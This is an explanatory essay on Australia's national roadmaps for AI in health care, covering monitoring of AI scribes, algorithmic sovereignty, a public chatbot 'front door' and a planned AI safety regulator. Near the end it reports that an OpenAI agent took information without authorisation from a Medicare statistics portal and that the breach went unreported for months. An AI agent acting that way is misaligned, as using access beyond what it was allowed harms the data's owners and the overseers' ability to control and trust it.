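After one year, Coiera was pleased overall. "I thought there would have been much more resistance," he told a conference in November 2024, according to The Medical Republic's *AI in health*. He was most pleased with the progress on safety, and said he was shocked that Ahpra had produced shared advice for the professions. He was less happy about consumers, where he had no results to report, and about research. The main funding bodies had reviewed past grants and counted more than $200 million for AI projects between 2015 and 2023, but Coiera's team calculated that this was under 1% of research spending. He also said there were no compelling studies of whether scribes were safe and effective.

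*Don't Walk. Run* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026), the Alliance's next roadmap, lists progress since 2023. The table compares that list with the original recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Progress listed in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. National AI in Healthcare Council | A whole-of-government approach led by the industry department; separate AI groups at the TGA, the Australian Digital Health Agency and NSW Health |
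| 2. Portability assessment and linked incident reporting | Neither |
| 3. Accreditation for organisations using AI | Implementation guidelines for hospitals |
| 4. Urgent warning about untested generative AI | TGA advice on generative AI; a Victorian advisory on unregulated AI in public health services |
| 5. National ethics framework suited to clinical AI | None |
| 6. Shared code of conduct | Ahpra's advice to health professionals |
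| 7. Codes for particular professions | Guidance for GPs, radiologists, physiotherapists and nurses |
| 8–10. Public education, Indigenous control of health data, clinicians' role in educating patients | None |
| 11. National procurement guidelines | None |
| 12 and 14. Support for local firms and a national health AI centre | Four centres to help businesses adopt AI, none of them for health care |
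| 13 and 15. Access to clinical data; analysis of new markets | None |
| 16. Targeted research funding | None |

Only the fourth, sixth and seventh recommendations have a clear match, and existing organisations could meet all three by publishing advice. The hospital guidelines partly address accreditation, but Coiera noted in 2024 that no accreditation requirement backed them. Nearly everything that needed new money, a change in the law or a new institution had still not been done. The list also includes the AI Safety Institute, the health department's review and a voluntary code from the medical software and technology industries, none of which the Alliance had asked for in 2023.

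It is hard to know how much of this progress the roadmap caused. Coiera said of Ahpra that "they listened", and he may be right, but the regulator was also dealing with practitioners who had already started using scribes. The GPs' and radiologists' colleges had been working on AI before the roadmap came out.

The Alliance missed its largest target, a fully funded national plan for AI in health care by 2025. In February of that year, *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Magrabi, 2025) still presented the aim as a formal plan by the end of the year. The government published a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, but it was for the whole economy. In July 2026, Coiera and colleagues wrote that Australia still had no coordinated national approach to AI in health care. They complained that governments and agencies were setting up multiple committees that duplicated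 one another's work, which was much the same problem the Council was supposed to solve.

When the Prime Minister made a further announcement on AI in 2026, Coiera thanked him for treating AI as a national priority but called the move "a little bit late". He said in The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert* that health care would still need its own policy, and that he did not think "moving at normal pace is going to get us there".

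## The 2026 roadmap: faster adoption under Australian control

A week after saying that a normal pace would not be enough, Coiera launched the Alliance's third national policy roadmap, "Don't Walk. Run.", on 22 July 2026. The roadmap drew on a survey of over 96 organisations in late 2025, followed by consultation on a draft with 38 people from 20 peak bodies and government agencies. Coiera and colleagues made 28 recommendations in eight priority areas and hoped for substantial progress within two to five years.

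They wanted to move quickly because, they wrote, a handful of big foreign technology companies had the money to become the "de-facto front-door" for people managing their health. Patients would ask a company's chatbot before they contacted a clinic, and the company could steer them towards particular services. The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming ‘hostage to geopolitics’ over healthcare AI* reported that Coiera named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies pursuing health products. He did not accept that helping people understand health information was very different from diagnosing them.

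He also cited the number of health questions people ask ChatGPT each week, though that figure does not measure how many of those people would otherwise have called a doctor.

Coiera wanted the health system to speed up because he did not expect the companies to slow down. Coiera (2026) explained in *Don’t walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare* that running meant moving "quickly and deliberately" to put governance, skills and research in place.

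### Who would decide and who would check

The Alliance's first request was for a well-funded, government-led national strategy for AI in health care, but it did not say how much this would cost. A National Health AI Expert Group would advise on policy and regulation, and the authors wanted it to respond faster than government advisory bodies usually do. Yet they proposed members from consumer groups, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, industry, health services, universities and several agencies, much like the Council they had proposed in 2023. They did not explain how such a broad group would work quickly, and a deadline for its advice would have helped.

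Health organisations that use AI on patients would need robust clinical governance, meaning processes that hold them accountable for the safety and quality of their care. These processes would cover how organisations buy and introduce a tool and how it performs afterwards, including what happens to patients. Independent reviewers would check the processes, perhaps as part of hospital accreditation. Organisations would also get guidance to prefer products that meet standards such as TGA approval, a much softer request than the pause Coiera wanted in 2023.

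Even good governance relies on clinicians to catch mistakes. In his August article, Coiera repeated his old warning about over-reliance on AI and added that clinicians could lose their diagnostic skills. He thought the risk might be greater for students and trainees, who have not fully developed those skills. The roadmap added that writing notes helps a doctor make sense of a case, so doctors who use AI scribes may do less of that thinking. It called for AI to become part of clinical training and for a national programme to train "Chief AI Officers" for health services.

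### Why monitoring matters more for generative AI

The authors asked for funding and immediate priority for post-market surveillance of AI in routine use. They expected generative AI to depend on this surveillance for its safety more than other AI does.

Testers can run fracture-detection software on thousands of old X-rays with known results, because it takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. An AI scribe has to handle any conversation and may word its note differently each time, so testing before sale can cover only a small part of the conversations it will be used for. The product may also change after the test, as the Alliance had warned in 2023.

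Monitoring can also find problems too rare for a trial like the one in Nairobi to detect, because a popular scribe could be used with far more patients in ordinary practice. But ordinary practice has no control group, so if clinics with scribes reported more drug errors, the cause might be the scribes, sicker patients or better reporting.

Checks before sale would continue in a different form. Coiera and colleagues suggested "predetermined change control", in which a manufacturer sets out in advance what it expects to update and how it will test each update. The regulator can then assess the plan without reassessing the whole product for each update.

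Existing incident reports depend on somebody noticing a mistake, and Australia has no formal way for primary care to report one. The authors therefore expected generative AI to need real-time monitoring of patient records and electronic prescriptions, but they did not describe how such a system would work.

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and another doctor later prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A monitor with access to the patient's older records could catch the conflict before a pharmacist hands over the drug. To trace the cause, it would also need a record that AI drafted the note, including the product and version. Similar alerts from different states could reveal a fault in the product.

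False alarms would be a serious problem. If one prescription in 1,000 contained an error, and the monitor caught 90% of errors but also flagged 1% of correct prescriptions, a million prescriptions would produce 900 useful alerts and almost 10,000 false ones. Pharmacists would soon learn to click past the alerts.

Somebody would also have to run the system, protect the records it reads and have the authority to withdraw a faulty product. Although this is an immediate priority, the roadmap proposes only that the TGA, the Australian Digital Health Agency and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care "jointly examine" their possible responsibilities.

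The plan is even weaker on general-purpose AI. It acknowledges that such AI still "evades scrutiny", but its 28 recommendations do not include asking Parliament to change the definition of a medical device. A monitor could link a bad prescription to ChatGPT only if the doctor had recorded using it.

### Algorithmic sovereignty

The 2026 roadmap repeats the 2023 article's call for "algorithmic sovereignty", the ability to produce or modify AI in Australia, and attaches four recommendations:

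- Recommendation 9 is to build enough local expertise, infrastructure and governance to reduce reliance on foreign companies.
- Recommendation 10 is to give health services the means to calibrate AI to their own patients.
- Recommendation 11 is to invest in methods such as federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and shares the changes to the model instead of the records.
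- Recommendation 12 is to provide national access to generative AI that is governed in Australia and suited to its health needs. Private companies could build it.

"Produce or modify" covers projects of very different sizes. Coiera told The Medical Republic that Australia could adapt open-source models, which anyone can download and run, or make agreements with foreign companies to keep their technology available under Australian control. He was not necessarily asking for the tens of billions of dollars that building a leading LLM from scratch might cost.

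His most urgent argument was that if Australia built generative AI into the foundations of health care without controlling it, "we become hostage to geopolitics". He compared this with the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Australia could not make its own vaccines and struggled to get enough. He asked what would happen if LLMs ran the entry points to My Aged Care, the government's gateway to aged care services, and were switched off because of an international dispute.

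In a similar case six weeks earlier, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company then disabled both models for all customers. The US later withdrew the controls, but Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported that Australian partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after Fable 5 had returned. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* noted that Australia was not exempt despite being an American ally, though experts disputed whether export controls could legally cover remote access to a model.

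The episode makes Coiera's scenario much easier to believe. But it involved only two new models, so it does not show that the US would cut off an older model that hospitals depended on. The episode also suggests that a local office or data centre is not enough protection if the supplier can still disable the model from overseas. A copy that Australia can legally keep running would be safer, even if the updates stopped. Health services would also need to practise switching to it.

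Coiera told The Medical Republic that an LLM might answer a question about childhood vaccination differently depending on whether it used Australian or American guidelines. He also wanted models that reflected the country's mix of illnesses and the needs of Indigenous people. A developer can address the vaccination problem by giving a foreign LLM the Australian guidelines, much as the developers of the Nairobi tool did with Kenyan ones. A tool that predicts who will become seriously ill is harder to fix with instructions and may need retraining on local records. The need to suit local conditions is therefore a good reason for recommendation 10, but a weaker one for a national LLM.

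On privacy, Coiera complained that companies promise to protect health data without disclosing how they use it to train models, or how easily someone could identify the patients. Keeping the data in Australia would not solve this. An Australian company could be just as secretive, and a foreign one might have to hand over data stored in Sydney if a court in its own country ordered it to. The roadmap asks for guidance on such demands. Federated learning would keep the raw records inside each hospital, but the roadmap acknowledges that machine learning models can still reveal patients' identities. Enforceable limits on what any company may do with patients' data would protect them more than using an Australian model.

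The last argument is economic. Coiera and colleagues did not want Australia to export its clinical data and then buy the models that others built with it. They warned that the country's $1.4 billion clinical trials industry could lose work to competitors who use AI to recruit and monitor patients more cheaply. They also quoted a market research firm's forecast that the Australian market for health AI would grow from $479.4 million in 2025 to $7.2 billion in 2033, which would require growth of about 40% a year.

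Annette Schmiede, who runs the Digital Health CRC, told The Medical Republic that sovereignty was in practice also a commercialisation problem, because local firms could not easily turn good research into widely used products. She wanted purchasing rules that let them compete for Australian contracts. The roadmap goes further and suggests that the rules support local industry where possible. This may well create jobs, but it could harm patients if a hospital chose a worse tool because it was Australian. Some of the Alliance's members would benefit from such a preference, which is another reason to judge products on their clinical results.

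### The case for buying the best foreign models

Coiera and colleagues reported a view "in some quarters" that Australia need only adopt the best of what other countries produce. They replied that "nothing is further from the truth", which is too dismissive. Foreign companies can spread the cost of a leading model over customers worldwide, while an Australian health model would have a small market and need constant updating. Money spent on it could not go to testing, training or adapting foreign tools. Coiera himself said that even North American models would need a great deal of work to fit Australian practice.

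A local model would also probably be less capable. The obvious starting point is an open model, and the strongest of these trail the best closed models by some months. Most of the leading open models come from China, so an Australian version would still begin with foreign technology, though nobody could switch it off from abroad. The capability gap matters less for routine work, and the research on ChatGPT in the Global South found that newer versions did not give safer health advice. The gap could matter more for a difficult diagnosis.

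Some foreign policy analysts drew a different lesson from the June cut-off. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026) argued that Australia must urgently secure its access to the most advanced foreign AI. Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* favoured "AI agency", a country's ability to influence outcomes and defend its interests even without full control of the technology. For a health service, that could mean contracts with several suppliers and guaranteed notice before any of them withdraws a model.

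Coiera's proposal for agreements with foreign companies is compatible with this approach. The remaining disagreement is over how much to spend on a local model, and the roadmap gives neither a price nor a standard of performance. Coiera asked of a backup, "how good is that backup?" Australia could test this before paying for one by having clinicians compare an adapted open model with the best foreign one on the same Australian cases. Until then, the evidence favours paying for local adaptation and a reliable backup over making an Australian LLM the first choice everywhere.

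### A public "front door"

The authors also worried that foreign companies or governments could manipulate the health information Australians receive. An Australian model would reduce this risk only if people used it, and millions already use ChatGPT. The Alliance therefore proposed that the government offer its own AI "front door".

Clay's *Roadmap proposes AI 'front door' to healthcare* described a national service that would help people find their way through My Aged Care and 1800 Medicare, the public health helpline. For example, someone worried about a parent who keeps falling could describe the problem once and learn whether to call an ambulance, book a GP or ask for an aged care assessment. The Alliance describes digital front doors more broadly, to include sending people to emergency care, booking appointments and explaining medical evidence.

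The roadmap also proposes a national campaign to build trust in health organisations and counter misinformation from public AI tools. It suggests that 1800 Medicare might lead the campaign. The helpline could then be encouraging people to trust its own chatbot while warning them about others that look and sound similar.

The two messages are compatible if the government's chatbot is safer, but the government would have to show that. The Oxford-led trial found that people often failed to use correct information from LLMs, and government branding would not prevent this. The front door would need testing with worried members of the public who leave out details, including people with limited English. The roadmap proposes "beacon" sites, where health services would introduce AI into routine care with fully funded evaluations, but it does not require the front door to pass such an evaluation before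 it opens nationally.

A general warning about AI might also frighten people away from the public service. A more useful campaign would teach habits that help with any chatbot, such as listing all symptoms and calling an ambulance for chest pain regardless of the reply. Coiera and colleagues suggested that the best way for people to learn to use AI safely might be through real services such as the helpline.

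### The cost of delay

This testing takes time, and some people think Australia is already moving too slowly. In June 2026, a month before the roadmap, The Medical Republic's *Slow has a body count* argued that officials should ask about the risk of moving too slowly instead of too quickly. It criticised the Health Data Hub, a government plan to combine My Health Record with other data for research, and predicted that the hub would take three to five years just to start.

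The author compared this with the US Mayo Clinic, which organised the de-identified records of 10 million patients so that outside researchers could use them without removing them. The author credited the Mayo project with an algorithm that detects pancreatic cancer three years before a clinician can. An Australian hospital or university could reportedly join in nine months for US$1–2 million. The author blamed the delay on incentives, because a failed experiment is more likely than a slow one to end a public servant's career.

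The article also described a "compliance trap", in which device rules could hold back Healthdirect, a government health advice service, while ChatGPT advises millions of people without approval. On this view, the realistic alternative to imperfect, supervised AI is the unsupervised AI already on people's phones.

That last point is hard to rebut, and it also applies to the Alliance's front door. A public chatbot that tells people whether they need an ambulance would have an obvious medical purpose, so it could face more scrutiny than a commercial chatbot whose maker says it has none. But the article doesn't estimate how many Australians have died because of delay. An algorithm that finds cancer early saves lives only if doctors can act on the result and don't harm too many healthy people with unnecessary tests. The tool tested in Nairobi did not clearly help patients recover. How much harm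 delay does depends on whether the tool works, and finding that out requires a trial.

The roadmap partly answers the objection. It called for a faster expert group, quicker data governance, and research funding for urgent questions outside the usual grant cycle. It favoured full services with evaluation over more pilots. However, it also called for a new strategy, more standards and independent reviews, all of which take time. It did not estimate the consequences of delay or say which tools could go ahead before the rest of the system was ready. It also did not adopt the article's most radical suggestion, that government should sometimes act first and ask the public for understanding afterwards.

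### The Office of AI and the planned regulator

The federal government was also moving faster on AI, but not mainly in health. On 15 July 2026, a week before the roadmap, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The office's job, as described in the department's *Office of AI*, is to coordinate new national standards, including rules for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese linked sovereignty to building AI capability "right here", but also to attracting investment from the leading AI companies. At a press conference the next month, he said the government would legislate the new AI laws early in 2027.

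Coiera welcomed the Office but wanted the detailed work on health to stay with the health department and its agencies. He told The Medical Republic that health care probably had "the most sophisticated regulations around AI" of any sector. That can still be true despite his complaints about unregulated scribes and chatbots, because the rules for devices are detailed but mostly don't cover those products. He also said the government needed to commit substantial resources. Schmiede agreed that the health department should lead, in close coordination with the new Office.

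The government then went further in response to an incident on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, took information without authorisation from a public portal for Medicare statistics. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised. On 10 November, Albanese announced plans for a regulator to enforce safety and security standards on every company that offers the most advanced AI models in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. The government had not yet set the penalties.

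The regulator could have authority over companies such as OpenAI whether or not they claim a medical purpose for their products. The TGA has struggled to establish such a purpose for general-purpose AI. But the government designed the standards in response to a security breach, and has not said that they would cover the accuracy of medical advice. An independent evaluator could find that a model resists hackers and follows its developer's instructions without testing how often it gives dangerous medical advice.
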